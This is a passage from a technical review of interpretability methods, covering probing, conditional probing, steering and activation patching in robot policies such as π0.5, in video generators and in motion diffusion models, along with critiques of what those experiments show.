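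Probes on single patches helped explain the change. In early layers, information about direction was tied to particular places in the image, so a probe trained on one half of the frame failed on the other. After the rise, probes could decode direction from individual patches, even in parts of the frame they had not been trained on.

The researchers tested how widely information about direction was spread across the activations. They fitted a probe, removed the dimensions it used, fitted another probe to what remained, and repeated this until the probes stopped working. This took about 40 to 50 rounds for direction in the middle of the network and up to 80 near the output, compared with about 20 for the possible-or-impossible judgement. An evaluator who removes only the dimensions one probe uses may therefore leave most of the information intact.

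Direction and the possible-or-impossible judgement also occupied nearly separate parts of the activation space. The average angle between them was mostly around 70°, and the direction dimensions captured 7% to 13% of the dimensions used for the judgement. Random sets of dimensions of the same sizes would overlap by about as much. Joseph and colleagues conclude that the encoder does not reuse direction to judge whether an event is possible, whereas a physics engine might. However, the lack of overlap does not rule out such reuse, because a network could use direction to compute the judgement and then store the result in separate dimensions.

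Their experiment on attention gives better evidence that the two can come apart. They blocked attention between nearby tokens in the zone and then repeated the probes:

| Attention blocked | Direction ($R^2$) | Possible or impossible (%) | ImageNet image classification (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3 | 33.7 |
| Nearby in space (up to 7 patches) | 0.93 | 62.2 | 33.5 |
| Nearby in time (up to 3 steps) | 0.83 | 51.9 | 30.3 |
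| Both (up to 3 patches and 1 step) | 0.14 | 61.7 | 33.1 |

Blocking attention to nearby moments reduced the judgement's accuracy almost to chance, while direction stayed largely decodable. Blocking both kinds of attention made direction nearly undecodable but left the judgement above chance. Image classification hardly changed, so the experiment also shows that local attention helps to produce both the judgement and the direction information. But each outcome was another probe's score, so the experiment does not show what V-JEPA 2's own predictions depend on. The same limitation applies to the researchers' attempt to edit the direction of motion inside the encoder.

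### Information a network contains and information it uses

Probes can find information that the network does not use, and miss information that it does use. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a small vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid and found both problems. The network had 12 layers and counted up to ten shapes without error. Like many vision transformers, it produced its answer from an extra token called CLS.

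One study compared probes with activation patching. In one experiment, the researchers took an image with two shapes and a copy with one of them removed. The remaining shape looked the same in both images. When they copied its middle-layer activation from the two-shape run into the one-shape run, the network's answer changed from one to two. Copying in the other direction changed the answer from two to one. The activation therefore carried some information about the total count, although probes could decode the count only weakly from it.

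In the final layers, probes decoded the count from the shapes' tokens with more than 90% accuracy, but copying these tokens no longer changed the answer. This is partly due to the model's design, since the other tokens cannot affect the output after the last attention step has passed information to the CLS token. Probes on the CLS token also exceeded 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying it changed the answer only near the end, probably because later layers were still overwriting it.

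Huang and Chang confirmed the pattern on 20 pairs of images. With more shapes, patching usually moved the answer towards the count in the source image without reaching it, which fits the weak probe scores. The network is far simpler than a robot policy, but the experiment still shows that a probe score cannot replace a causal test.

Buurmeijer and colleagues did test cause and effect, by using probes to control VLAs. Suppose a probe predicts from the activations that the arm will lift an object by 0.12 metres and the user wants at least 0.20. If $\hat\xi$ is the prediction and $\xi_{\min}$ the minimum, their controller adds the vector

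$$u=(\xi_{\min}-\hat\xi)\,\frac{W}{\lVert W\rVert^2}$$

to every token at that layer. This is the smallest change that raises the probe's prediction to exactly 0.20. If the prediction already meets the requirement, the controller adds nothing.

The formula guarantees a change in the probe's prediction but not in the robot's behaviour. In π0 and π0-FAST, pushing activations further along a probe's direction generally changed the corresponding motor command more. The researchers then ran π0.5 with the controller in simulation and on a real arm. The table gives the percentage of rollouts with the desired behaviour, based on 100 rollouts for the wine bottle and 50 for each of the others. "Value vectors" is an earlier method that changes activations without using a probe.

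| Desired behaviour | Unmodified π0.5 | Different prompt | Value vectors | Probe-based control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle by its base (simulation) | 28 | 40 | 3 | 73 |
| Grasp a coffee mug by its handle | 14 | 46 | 38 | 74 |
| Choose a banana over a metal fork for a blender | 52 | 40 | 64 | 100 |
| Choose a glass bowl over a plastic one for an oven | 48 | 62 | 94 | 100 |

These are large effects, and the controller added only about 1% to the computing time. Simply clipping the motor commands also worked well for limiting how high the arm lifts an object, so access to activations was most useful for choices that are hard to express as a limit on movement.

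The experiment shows that the probe directions can influence behaviour, but not that they determined the robot's choice in the unmodified runs. An evaluator would still have to find the difference that led π0.5 to grasp the mug by its rim.

Research on ignored instructions shows why this distinction matters for repairing a policy. Jiang and colleagues gave four policies instructions naming a different object in a familiar LIBERO scene, and the arm went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials. Probes on two of the policies, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, identified the newly requested object almost perfectly. The researchers conclude that the policies encode the request but that it does not control the action. But their probes used the averaged instruction tokens, which include the object's name. A probe on the raw instruction would presumably do just as well, so the result mainly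 shows that the name could still be recovered from the activations.

In *Beyond Linear Decodability*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a probe on the image tokens of OpenWAM, a world action model, to tell whether an image patch belonged to the object named in the instruction. The probe averaged 51.5% across layers, barely above the 50% from guessing, so the image tokens hardly indicated which object was named, even though the model had received the name. After they trained the model on scenes that each came with several possible instructions, it followed instructions much better and the probe's average rose to 77.5%.

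They then tested whether this faint mark affected the robot's actions. Suppose a scene contains objects A and B. Let $\Delta_A$ be the activation at A minus the activation at B when the instruction names A, and $\Delta_B$ the same difference when it names B. The appearance of the objects and the model's habitual preference contribute equally to both, so subtracting one from the other leaves only the effect of the instruction:

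$$I=\frac{\Delta_A-\Delta_B}{2}$$

Strengthening $I$ at the requested object raised OpenWAM's success rate on a set of picking tasks from 3.8% to 53.0% without retraining. Moving the habitual preference to the requested object worked about as well, at 50.8%. Ji and colleagues argue that the instruction influences the model's actions but a stronger habit overrides it. If they are right, a developer can fix the fault by strengthening the existing signal. Ji and colleagues did this in training by rewarding the model for making the requested object decodable, which raised success on a broader set of tasks from 5.1% to 65.1%. It is unclear whether π0.5 has the same fault, since it combines images and language differently.

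### What a probe can contribute to an evaluation

For the arm that reaches for a bottle's old position, the evaluator can fit probes to the token activations in the vision-language part and the action expert. If the probes can decode the new position from the image tokens, and do so much more accurately than probes fitted to an untrained network, the policy has encoded the move. If the new position is decodable from the image tokens but not from the action expert, the evaluator can next examine the attention between the two parts.

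A drop in decodability between layers can mean that the network has discarded the information or stored it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Either could explain the decline towards the output of V-JEPA 2. Joseph and colleagues trained new predictors on the activations of each layer of one V-JEPA 2 model, and those trained on the middle layers detected impossible events best. This suggests that the middle layers hold the information in a more usable form, even if some of it remains in the final layer.

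A low score at every layer is also only weak evidence that information is missing. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) compared several kinds of probe on a benchmark of paired physics videos. For V-JEPA models, linear probes scored about 43% to 48%, small neural networks scored 72% to 88%, and probes that could also attend to the order of events scored more than 93%. An evaluator should try a more flexible probe before deciding that something is absent. But flexible probes can do more of the computation themselves, so the comparison with an untrained network becomes more important.

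The evidence that a network lacks some information is strongest when there is also a reason it could not have it, as with velocity in a single frame. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that a planner that compares single frames with a picture of the goal cannot distinguish stopping at the goal from passing through it at speed, and predicted that it would do badly at tasks that require stopping. They tested this in three simulated environments by comparing the model with a version that had an added code for motion. On a pendulum task, the version with the motion code finished 55% closer to the goal on average, and the version without it made corrections that were worse than doing nothing.

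This is a forecast of a failure from what a model's activations lack, although the argument came from the model's design and the probes only confirmed it. The researchers also built the environments so that velocity would matter, and they found no benefit when planning on PushT, an existing benchmark in which a robot pushes a block. Probes are harder to use this way when nobody knows what might be missing, because the evaluator has to choose a quantity and obtain labels for it before fitting a probe.

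## Do video generators represent physics that their output lacks?

When a video generator shows a cup passing through a table, its activations may still distinguish possible events from impossible ones. If so, an evaluator could find evidence in the activations that is missing from the video. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026) argues that this happens, and that video generators "know more than they show". Five months later, *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, 2026) objected that the usual comparisons cannot establish this.

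### Running a video generator backwards

To probe a generator for physical plausibility, an evaluator needs its activations for videos labeled possible or impossible. The IntPhys and InfLevel benchmarks supply such videos, but the generator did not make them, so there are no denoising steps to record. Esmati and colleagues recover approximate steps by reverse sampling, which runs the denoising process backward from the finished video to noise.

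They did this for Wan, CogVideoX and LTX-Video. All three generators work on a compressed version of the video, the latent, which a separate network produces. Let $Z_t$ be the partly denoised latent, with $t$ running from 0 (noise) to 1 (finished clip), and let $v$ be the generator's output. As in π0's denoising, a forward step of size $h$ adds $h\,v(Z_t,\,t)$ to the latent. Undoing this step exactly would require $v$ at $Z_t$, which is the unknown. Esmati and colleagues use its value at the known end of the step instead:

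$$Z_t \approx Z_{t+h} - h\,v(Z_{t+h},\,t+h)$$

The accumulated error shrinks in proportion to the step size. Running the generator forward again from the recovered noise reproduced the original clip with minor artefacts.

Esmati and colleagues used 100 denoising steps, averaged the activations in each transformer block over all tokens, and fitted a linear probe to each block to classify clips as possible or impossible. Halfway through denoising, the probes on the video generator Wan averaged 81.27% across blocks and both benchmarks, compared with 71.36% for the video encoder V-JEPA 2. Linear probes on the latents scored 50%, which is chance. The researchers conclude that the latents contain no information about plausibility and that the transformer constructs it.

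Averaging across blocks exaggerates the generators' lead over V-JEPA 2, because V-JEPA 2's early layers score at chance on IntPhys. On the harder IntPhys 2 benchmark, all the generators and encoders scored between about 55% and 68%, and the generators had no overall lead. The chance score on the latents matters more than the lead, because the claim that the transformer constructs the information depends on it.

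Reversing the sampler in 20 steps instead of 100 also reduced probe accuracy from 82% to 57%, although the reconstructed video still looked good. Esmati and colleagues infer that the physical information belongs to the exact path from noise to video. This could explain the weaker results in *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise* (Tang, Zhong and Ding, 2026), which added random noise to videos directly rather than reversing the sampler. On videos that CogVideoX had generated, linear probes on its activations reached a ROC-AUC of at most 0.64, compared with about 0.54 for the noisy latent.

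However, *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* also added noise directly, and its probes on Wan and CogVideoX had a median $R^2$ of about 0.98 for quantities such as speed and direction, so leaving the exact path does not destroy all physical information. Tang and colleagues were predicting human judgements of generated videos, which may be harder to predict.

### What the noise interventions add

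Esmati and colleagues also tested which blocks affect the video. For 180 physically possible scenes, they ran Wan forward from the recovered noise, adding random noise to one block's activations at every denoising step. They then reversed the resulting video and used their probes to score how implausible it had become.

Adding noise to blocks 3 to 5 of Wan's 30 increased implausibility most, although plausibility was easiest to decode around block 22. In CogVideoX, noise had the most effect in the first few blocks, while LTX-Video was sensitive to noise in both early and late blocks. As in Huang and Chang's counting network, probes worked best in different places from where changes had the most effect.

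This shows that early blocks influence the video, but it doesn't show that they do so through information about physics. Noise in an early block passes through every later one and can damage colour and texture as well as motion. The probes were not trained on such damaged videos and may classify them as implausible for that reason. Esmati and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may inherit the probes' biases.

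Their experiments also leave a gap in the argument that generators represent physics their videos violate. They probed activations for benchmark clips and cited other studies as evidence that generators break physical laws. They did not test whether physically impossible events in a generator's own videos could be detected from the activations that produced them.

### The estimate at every denoising step

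Ghorbani set out to find hidden physical knowledge in models that generate human motion, and ended up disputing the evidence for it. The objection starts from the fact that a diffusion model has an estimate of the finished sample at every step. In flow matching, $v$ points from the noise to the finished sample, so following it for the remaining distance gives

$$\hat Z = Z_t + (1-t)\,v(Z_t,\,t)$$

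If one number starts at −0.2 and the network outputs 1.0 in the first step, the estimate is already 0.8. Early estimates are usually rough and improve as denoising proceeds.

The network computes this estimate from its activations $a$ and the noisy input $Z_t$. The data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, states that processing data cannot add information about anything else. For any property $y$ of the final sample and a text prompt $u$, it follows that

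$$I(y;\hat Z)\ \le\ I(y;a,Z_t)\ \le\ I(y;Z_t,u)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The first inequality means that the activations and noisy input always contain at least as much information as the estimate. In this sense, the claim that a model "knows more than it shows" is trivially true of every diffusion model. The second inequality means that the activations contain no more information than the noisy input and the prompt. In reverse sampling, everything follows from the clean latent and the prompt, so the transformer cannot add information about plausibility that they lack.

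But mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, and a linear probe has far less. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines usable information as the improvement in prediction available to a particular family of readers, such as linear models. The paper gives the example of an intercepted message in code, which contains all the information about the enemy's plans, though a reader who cannot decrypt it learns nothing. Decrypting the message makes the plans usable without adding any mutual information.

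A transformer can likewise turn information about plausibility into a form that a linear probe can read. The probe's success doesn't show that the output lacks this information, since a more flexible readout might recover it from the output.

### Measuring what a layer adds

To test for hidden knowledge, Ghorbani measures how much a layer's activations improve a prediction already based on the estimate:

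$$\text{gain} = R^2(\text{estimate + layer}) - R^2(\text{estimate})$$

This is a form of conditional probing, which Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) developed for language models in *Conditional probing*. Comparing separate scores for the layer and the estimate can hide what the layer adds. Suppose the speed of a fall depends equally on two independent factors, one readable only from the estimate and the other only from the layer. Each readout alone would have an $R^2$ of 0.5, but together they would reach 1.0, so the layer would add 0.5 to the estimate's score.

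Ghorbani ran the test on MotionDiffuse and two versions of MDM, which turn a sentence into six seconds of human movement. These models output body positions rather than pixels, so the physics of each estimate can be calculated directly from the positions. For a jump, Ghorbani fitted a parabola to the height of the centre of mass while the body was in the air, which gives its downward acceleration. A real body accelerates downward at 9.81 m/s². Ghorbani counted a figure as floating if it hung in the air and accelerated downward at less than 2 m/s². Floating was the models' most common physical fault.

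The readouts could be linear models or small neural networks, and Ghorbani tuned them all the same way on held-out prompts. The combined readout could also leave out the layer's activations if they did not help. The table gives results for the 50-step version of MDM, a fifth of the way through denoising. The balance and fall rate rows use $R^2$, and the other two use ROC-AUC.

| Property of the final motion | Calculated from the estimate | Linear probe on the layer | Tuned readout of the estimate | Tuned readout of both | Gain |
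|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 0.784 | 0.850 | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.000 |
| In flight or not | 0.876 | 0.977 | 0.976 | 0.972 | −0.004 |
| Floating or falling | 0.837 | 0.971 | 0.974 | 0.974 | 0.000 |
| Fall rate of jumps | 0.152 | 0.374 | 0.351 | 0.428 | +0.077 |

In the first two columns of scores, the probe on the layer always beats the simple calculation, but this may not reflect hidden knowledge, because training gives the probe an advantage. With an equally careful readout of the estimate, the advantage disappears for balance, flight and floating. Across all three models, the gain for balance and flight was at most 0.01. (The small negative gain comes from fitting a larger readout to limited data.) To check that the test could detect a gain this small, Ghorbani planted an artificial signal worth 0.005 of $R^2$ in the layer, and the measured gain for balance was 0.013.

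The exception is the fall rate of jumps, where adding the layer reduced the unexplained variance by about 12%, from 0.649 to 0.572. This gain of 0.077 shrank to 0.043 at 40% of denoising and to less than 0.02 at 60%. It has to disappear by the end of denoising, because the final motion follows from the estimate. The 1,000-step version of MDM had a similar early gain of 0.076. On MotionDiffuse the gain was only 0.025, and it disappeared when Ghorbani refitted the readouts with a different split of the data.

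A stronger readout than those Ghorbani tried might extract more from the layers. The test's labels also describe the motion that the model goes on to produce, so the test can show whether activations reveal a coming fault before the estimate does. It would miss other hidden knowledge, such as a correct fall rate that the model computed and then failed to use.

### Plausibility in Wan's input

Ghorbani also retested the claim that Wan's latent contains no information about plausibility. Esmati and colleagues' public code does not include their test of the latents, so Ghorbani reconstructed it for 360 IntPhys videos. A linear readout of the averaged latent again scored at about chance. Averaging over time discards the order of events, but linear readouts that kept the time axis did hardly better, with or without a coarse 4 × 4 grid of image regions. They correctly ranked 50% to 55% of pairs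 of a possible and an impossible video.

Ghorbani then computed the absolute change in each region between consecutive latent frames. A linear readout of these changes ranked 77.9% of pairs correctly, or 79.6% when it also received the original grid values. With shuffled labels, the readout that received both exceeded 56.7% only one time in twenty.

Taking the absolute value of the change in the latent can help a linear readout detect opposite events. Suppose an object's sudden appearance changes the latent by $d$ and its disappearance changes it by $-d$. A linear readout of the signed change that scores the appearance above no change must score the disappearance below it. The absolute change is the same for both events, so a linear readout of it can score both above no change.

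The information was therefore already in the latent, but the transformer may still make it much easier to use. The 79.6% is not comparable with Esmati and colleagues' 81.27%, because they classified one video at a time, which is harder than ranking a pair. On single videos, Ghorbani's readout scored 62.1%, though the 81.27% average also includes InfLevel, which Ghorbani did not test. Esmati and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, but they could fairly cite the remaining difference as evidence that the transformer does useful physical computation, which Ghorbani does not deny.

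### Five checks for claims of hidden knowledge

Ghorbani recommends that researchers make five checks before they claim to have found hidden knowledge:

1. Give the estimate as good a readout as the activations get, and measure what each layer adds. Plant a known signal to confirm that the test can find one.
2. Compare samples that share a prompt or scene, and vary the amount of training data. MDM almost always produces floating figures when asked for someone walking on a balance beam, because it generates no beam, so a probe could predict floating just by recognising the prompt. Training size can also reverse a result. With only 25 training prompts, calculating balance directly from the estimate beat every trained readout.
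3. Try simple fixed transformations of the input, such as absolute changes, before deciding that it lacks some information.
4. Find out what makes the target vary. In Ghorbani's main data for MDM, about 80% of the frames with a gravity label came from floating figures. A probe for gravity was therefore mostly detecting whether the figure floated, rather than how fast it fell.
5. If the aim is to stop bad samples early, compare the probe with a score of the estimate, and calculate what a perfect detector would save.

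The last check limits the practical case for using activations. Ghorbani tested a simple rule that stops generation if the 50-step MDM's estimate shows floating a fifth of the way through denoising. Of the motions this rule flagged, 80% floated in the end, and it caught 59% of all floating motions. Stopping early saved 3.4% to 6.7% of the computing needed to finish every motion and regenerate the ones that float, depending on how many floating motions were acceptable. Probes on the activations did about as well, and even a perfect detector would have saved only 6.7% to 14.9%.

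Tang and colleagues reported a larger benefit for video. They used a small network on CogVideoX's activations to discard unpromising videos during denoising, which took 37% less time than finishing several videos and choosing the best, with similar physical consistency. But they did not compare this network with an equally well-trained readout of the unfinished video, so it is unclear whether the activations were necessary.

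### How far the result carries to video and driving

The data-processing argument applies to any diffusion model, but Ghorbani measured the gains only on human motion. A video generator's estimate is an unfinished video, so a readout has to locate the objects before it can measure how they move. The readout may therefore miss information that is easier to get from the activations, which would leave more room for a gain. Ghorbani proposes measuring how fast a tracked object falls in generated videos and testing what the layers' activations add to the estimate.

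*Does Physics Live in the Activations?* is some of the best evidence that the gain could be larger for video. Linear probes on activations from a single moment predicted gravity with an $R^2$ of 0.41 to 0.81 in three generators, compared with 0.07 to 0.12 for the clean latent at the same moment. But the probes on the latent were also linear, and gravity depends on how position changes over several frames. A nonlinear readout of the whole latent might remove much of the difference.

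The same paper showed that generators use some of this information. When a random start produced a ball rolling left, pushing the activations along the probe's direction for rolling right could reverse it. In all three generators, this worked more often than asking for a rightward roll in the prompt, which worked in 30% of cases for Wan and in 4% or fewer for the other two. Pushing towards the left reversed none of the balls. This is good evidence that the direction affects the output, but not that the generators represent physics their output lacks, because the effect is visible in the video.

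*Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (Zhang, Leng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to robot policies by studying driving. Three planners each started 16 possible routes per scene from different noise, and the study tried to pick the best route after one denoising step. In three of four settings, a linear probe on the activations chose better routes than a selector that knew the true quality of each route's first estimate. With one camera, the routes chosen for the planner Alpamayo ended up an average of 3.09 metres from the recorded drive with the probe and 3.41 metres with the selector. With four cameras, the selector did better, averaging 1.45 metres compared with 1.72 for the probe.

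This result may not show that the activations contain more than the estimate, because the selector chose the best early estimate on the assumption that it would become the best final route, while the probe was trained to predict the final route's quality. The study did not include a readout trained on the early estimates, which could learn which kinds of error the planner later corrects.

The study's results depended on the choice of readout. Choosing routes with a linear readout of Alpamayo's starting noise gave an error of 3.79 metres, slightly worse than the 3.76 metres from choosing at random. A small neural network given the same noise reduced the error to 3.26 metres, before the planner had taken any denoising steps. Robot policies such as π0 also compute an estimate of the action chunk at every denoising step, so an evaluator could run Ghorbani's test on them directly.

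## Activation patching: testing what drives a robot's actions

A robot arm may reach for a bottle's old position even though a probe finds the new position in the policy's activations. The probe can't show whether the arm's movement depends on those activations, but activation patching can test this.

### How to patch an activation

Suppose an apple and a banana lie on a table. In the clean run, an evaluator asks the policy to pick up the apple and records its activations. In the altered run, the scene is the same but the instruction names the banana, so the arm moves towards the banana. The evaluator then repeats the altered run, but replaces the activation at one layer and one token with the corresponding activation from the clean run. Later layers recompute everything that depends on it. If the arm now moves towards the apple, the clean-run activation carried information that affects where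 the arm goes.

If $a_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and $M$ is any number that summarises the output, the effect of the swap is

$$M(\text{altered run with } a_\ell^{\text{clean}})-M(\text{altered run})$$

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) uses a scaled version for robot arms that compares whole paths:

$$E=\frac{\langle p_{\text{patch}}-p_{\text{alt}},\ p_{\text{ref}}-p_{\text{alt}}\rangle}{\lVert p_{\text{ref}}-p_{\text{alt}}\rVert^2}$$

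Here $p_{\text{alt}}$ is the path to the banana, $p_{\text{ref}}$ the path to the apple and $p_{\text{patch}}$ the path after the swap. If every point of the patched path lies 40% of the way from the banana path to the apple path, $E$ is 0.4. Policies that denoise need the same starting noise in all these runs, because different noise alone can change the path.

The result also depends on how much of the network comes after the swap. If the evaluator swaps an activation in an early layer, the rest of the network processes it before it affects the output. A swap in the last layer changes the output directly, whatever the activation represents.

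Buurmeijer and colleagues' probe-based control is an example of steering, a related method. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) were the first to steer VLAs through their activations, in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*. They chose neurons whose output weights pointed towards words such as "slow" or "up" and fixed their activations at a high value. On a real arm running π0-FAST, the "slow" and "low" neurons had the intended effect, but the "fast" and "high" neurons hardly changed the movement.

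### Replaying one task's activations in another scene

Grant and colleagues extended patching from single outputs to whole rollouts. They wanted to know whether a policy pursues the object it has been asked for or replays a path from training. They recorded a policy's activations while it completed task A, then gave it scene B with B's instruction. At every time step $t$ they overwrote the live activations $H$ in a chosen set of layers:

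$$H_t^{B,(\ell)} \leftarrow H_t^{A,(\ell)}$$

They reasoned that a policy with a concept of the task would use the visible scene to find B's object, while one that replays coordinates would follow A's path. They overwrote layers 16 and 17 of π0.5's action expert at all 50 command tokens.

To score each step, they compared the injected run's command with the commands from ordinary runs of A and B. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two commands point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated:

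$$\Delta_t=\cos(\text{injected},A)-\cos(\text{injected},B)$$

The override rate is the share of steps closer to A, leaving out near-ties:

$$\text{override rate}=\Pr\left[\Delta_t>0.05\ \middle|\ |\Delta_t|>0.05\right]$$

Besides π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T N1.5, they tested X-VLA, which is designed to control several kinds of robot, and SmolVLA, a small model with 450 million parameters.

| Model | Override rate, near-ties excluded (%) | Near-ties included (%) | Success at task B (%) |
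|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 2.6 |
| X-VLA | 99.8 | 52.8 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4 | 77.9 | 5.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| SmolVLA | 52.1 | 52.1 | 0.0 |

Excluding near-ties makes a large difference for X-VLA, because 60% of its steps were near-ties. Its rate on the same measure is 39.5% when every step is counted. The 52.8% in the table and GR00T's 6.7% come from comparing the arm's velocity rather than the commands. GR00T had few near-ties on the velocity measure, so its low score there mostly reflects the change of measure. Only π0.5's result is clear and the same either way.

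SmolVLA's 52.1% is the average of two different experiments. Injection into its action expert gave 78.6%, and injection into its vision-language part gave 25.6%. Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's resistance to the way its two parts alternate. But for technical reasons they could overwrite only part of what each layer computes, so live information still got past the injection. This weaker intervention could explain the lower rate just as well.

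In control tests on π0.5, random vectors of the same size as the recorded activations produced an override rate of 45.5% over 200 rollouts, about what chance would give. Feeding in the recorded steps in shuffled order reduced the rate only from 100% to 87.0%. The overall shape of the arm's path was closer to A's in 87.0% of 338 rollouts, but in only 45.8% on the suite of long tasks.

They also repeated the experiment on a UR10e, an industrial arm, with a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on seven tabletop tasks. When they injected activations from a block-stacking run, the arm stacked blocks in all 26 trials, although the instruction was to put a plush toy in a bowl. When they instead injected activations from the toy task and told the arm to stack blocks, it put the toy in the bowl in 18 of 26 trials. The other eight went wrong only after the gripper failed to grasp the soft toy. Without injection,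 the arm never did the task it wasn't told to do in 49 trials.

They then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from where it was during the recording. In all 50 trials with injection, the arm went to the recorded position. It closed its gripper on empty air, or picked up the wrong block if one was there. Grant and colleagues conclude that π0.5 has learned "coordinate-bound motor programs", and that these explain why policies fail when objects move.

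### Why the injection would replay any policy

The action expert in π0.5 has 18 layers, numbered 0 to 17, so no layers follow the injection at layer 17. The only remaining step converts the final activations into the denoising direction $v$. The network still processes the new images and instruction, but they cannot affect the motor commands because the injection overwrites the final activation of every command token.

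Grant and colleagues' own account of the robot trials makes this explicit. With the activations overwritten, each denoising step adds the same $v$ as in the recorded run. If $\epsilon_A$ was the starting noise in that run and $\epsilon_B$ is the noise in the new one, the recorded steps add up to $A_{\text{rec}}-\epsilon_A$, where $A_{\text{rec}}$ is the recorded action chunk. The new chunk is therefore

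$$\epsilon_B+(A_{\text{rec}}-\epsilon_A)=A_{\text{rec}}+(\epsilon_B-\epsilon_A)$$

If both runs start from the same noise, the policy outputs exactly the recorded commands. Grant and colleagues confirmed this in simulation and reused the recorded noise on the UR10e. In their main simulated experiments, they used fresh noise, which added errors two to four times the size of the action in the two cases they measured.

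A policy with no coordinate-bound programs would therefore give the same result. For example, an ideal policy might find the cup afresh in every image. Its final activations in scene A would encode the motor commands for reaching the cup in that scene. Injecting those activations into scene B would produce the same commands, so the arm would go to where the cup was in scene A. An override rate near 100% was almost guaranteed, so it is not evidence about how π0.5 represents the task.

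Most of the controls do not address this problem. Random vectors fail to reproduce task A because they do not encode A's commands. Shuffling the steps replays the same commands in a different order, which still looks more like A than B. Grant and colleagues also found that the override rate stayed at 100% when they fine-tuned π0.5 on a tenth of the data, as expected if the injection simply replays commands. For the same reason, injection at these layers cannot test their prediction that policies trained on more varied data will be harder to override.

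A more informative control mixed the live and recorded activations. With equal weights, 34 of 35 rollouts still followed A, although the policy could now respond to what it saw. This is more than an even mix of the two tasks' commands would suggest. The reason may be that the arm soon reaches positions missing from B's demonstrations, where the live activations provide little useful guidance. But the recorded commands still make up about half of the output, so this control also mainly tests how two sets of commands combine.

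Grant and colleagues injected activations into OpenVLA-OFT at early, middle and late layers, but this wider range does not necessarily make it a better test. The model processes images, instruction and commands in a single stream. If the injection overwrites a layer's whole output, it also replaces the view of the scene, and later layers receive only information from scene A.

In the UR10e trials without injection, the experimenters moved the object and gave the ordinary instruction for the task, and the policy reached the object in its new position. Grant and colleagues accept that the fixed coordinates therefore belong to "the injected program". The unmodified policy was following the object, at least for shifts of this size.

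### Patching before the action expert

Patching activations before they reach the action expert, which then computes the movement, is a better test of what the policy represents. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, using a π0.5 fine-tuned on LIBERO. In each rollout, they replaced everything the action expert reads from the vision-language part with a version computed from another task's first image and instruction. The other task's object was also in the scene.

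The arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 rollouts, compared with none of 200 without the swap. It never completed the other task, as expected, since the action expert had only a single frozen image to work from. The same experiment on GR00T N1.7 redirected 121 of 200 rollouts. Unlike late injection, the swap could have failed, because the action expert had to turn the copied activations into new commands. The results therefore show that the vision-language part helps determine the target. But the swap replaced both the instruction and the image, so the experiment cannot separate the choice of object from the choice of location.

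*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* separates them by swapping the positions of two objects. Suppose the apple is on the left, the banana is on the right, and the instruction is to pick up the apple. The copied activations come from a second run, where the positions are reversed and the instruction is to pick up the banana. The arm goes left in both runs. If the copied activations carry the object's identity, the arm in the first run should now go right, where the banana is. If they carry a location, the arm should still go left.

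All three VLAs tested (π0.5, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot) represented both the object's identity and its location, but in different places. In the early to middle layers, the token for the object's name determined which object the arm reached for. In the middle to late layers, other text tokens carried the object's location. π0.5 also stored the location in its image tokens, probably because, unlike those in the other two models, they can attend to the instruction. So a policy can start with an object's identity and work out where it is in the current scene, which it would not need to do if it were replaying a stored path. The patching covered only the first moment of each episode, before the arm had moved.

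The action expert took most of this information from a few neighbouring layers. In MolmoBot, patching what the expert reads from layer 24 alone moved the path more than halfway to the reference, and patching three layers around layer 24 moved it nearly 70% of the way. The researchers reasoned that if the other layers matter little, as this result suggests, MolmoBot should work without its connections to them.

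They trained a version that kept only 3 of the 36 connections. It succeeded in 46.7% of 3,000 rollouts, compared with 46.9% for the original, and needed a third less computation. As a control, they adapted the original model to use a single connection. Keeping layer 24 gave 44.5% success, while keeping layer 12 gave 17.8%. Patching had correctly identified which connections the policy needed. The trials therefore confirmed a forecast of how redesigning the model would affect its behaviour, but not a forecast of a failure in the existing model.

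### How much the instruction matters

Grant and colleagues also varied the instructions without changing any activations. With a blank instruction, π0.5's success fell from 91.0% to 31.6% on LIBERO's Object suite and from 92.6% to 5.8% on the Goal suite, where ten tasks share one scene. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 96.0% of rollouts on the Object suite, much as in Fei and colleagues' tests. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it in 29 of 30 rollouts. Yet probes on the late layers of all five VLAs classified the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy. Grant and colleagues conclude that the policies encode the instruction but in most cases rely on it only when the scene leaves the goal unclear.

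SmolVLA is an exception to this pattern, since it failed all 500 rollouts on the Object suite when the instruction was blank. π0.5 also lost most of its success on that suite without an instruction, although the scene should have been enough to identify the task. Language seems to matter for starting a familiar task even when it has little influence on which task the policy performs.

A patching experiment on π0.5's vision-language part gives stronger evidence about how the instruction acts. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler words of the same length, and success on the Goal suite fell from 139 of 150 rollouts to 12. When they copied in the activations of the real instruction's tokens, success returned to 137. Adding a single direction at layer 2 raised it to 113, while adding a random direction gave 6 successes and adding one from a different task gave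 2. The policy saw live images throughout, and most of the network came after the edit. The experiment therefore shows that these early activations can set the goal when the instruction does not provide one. It did not test whether they can override an instruction that names a different goal.

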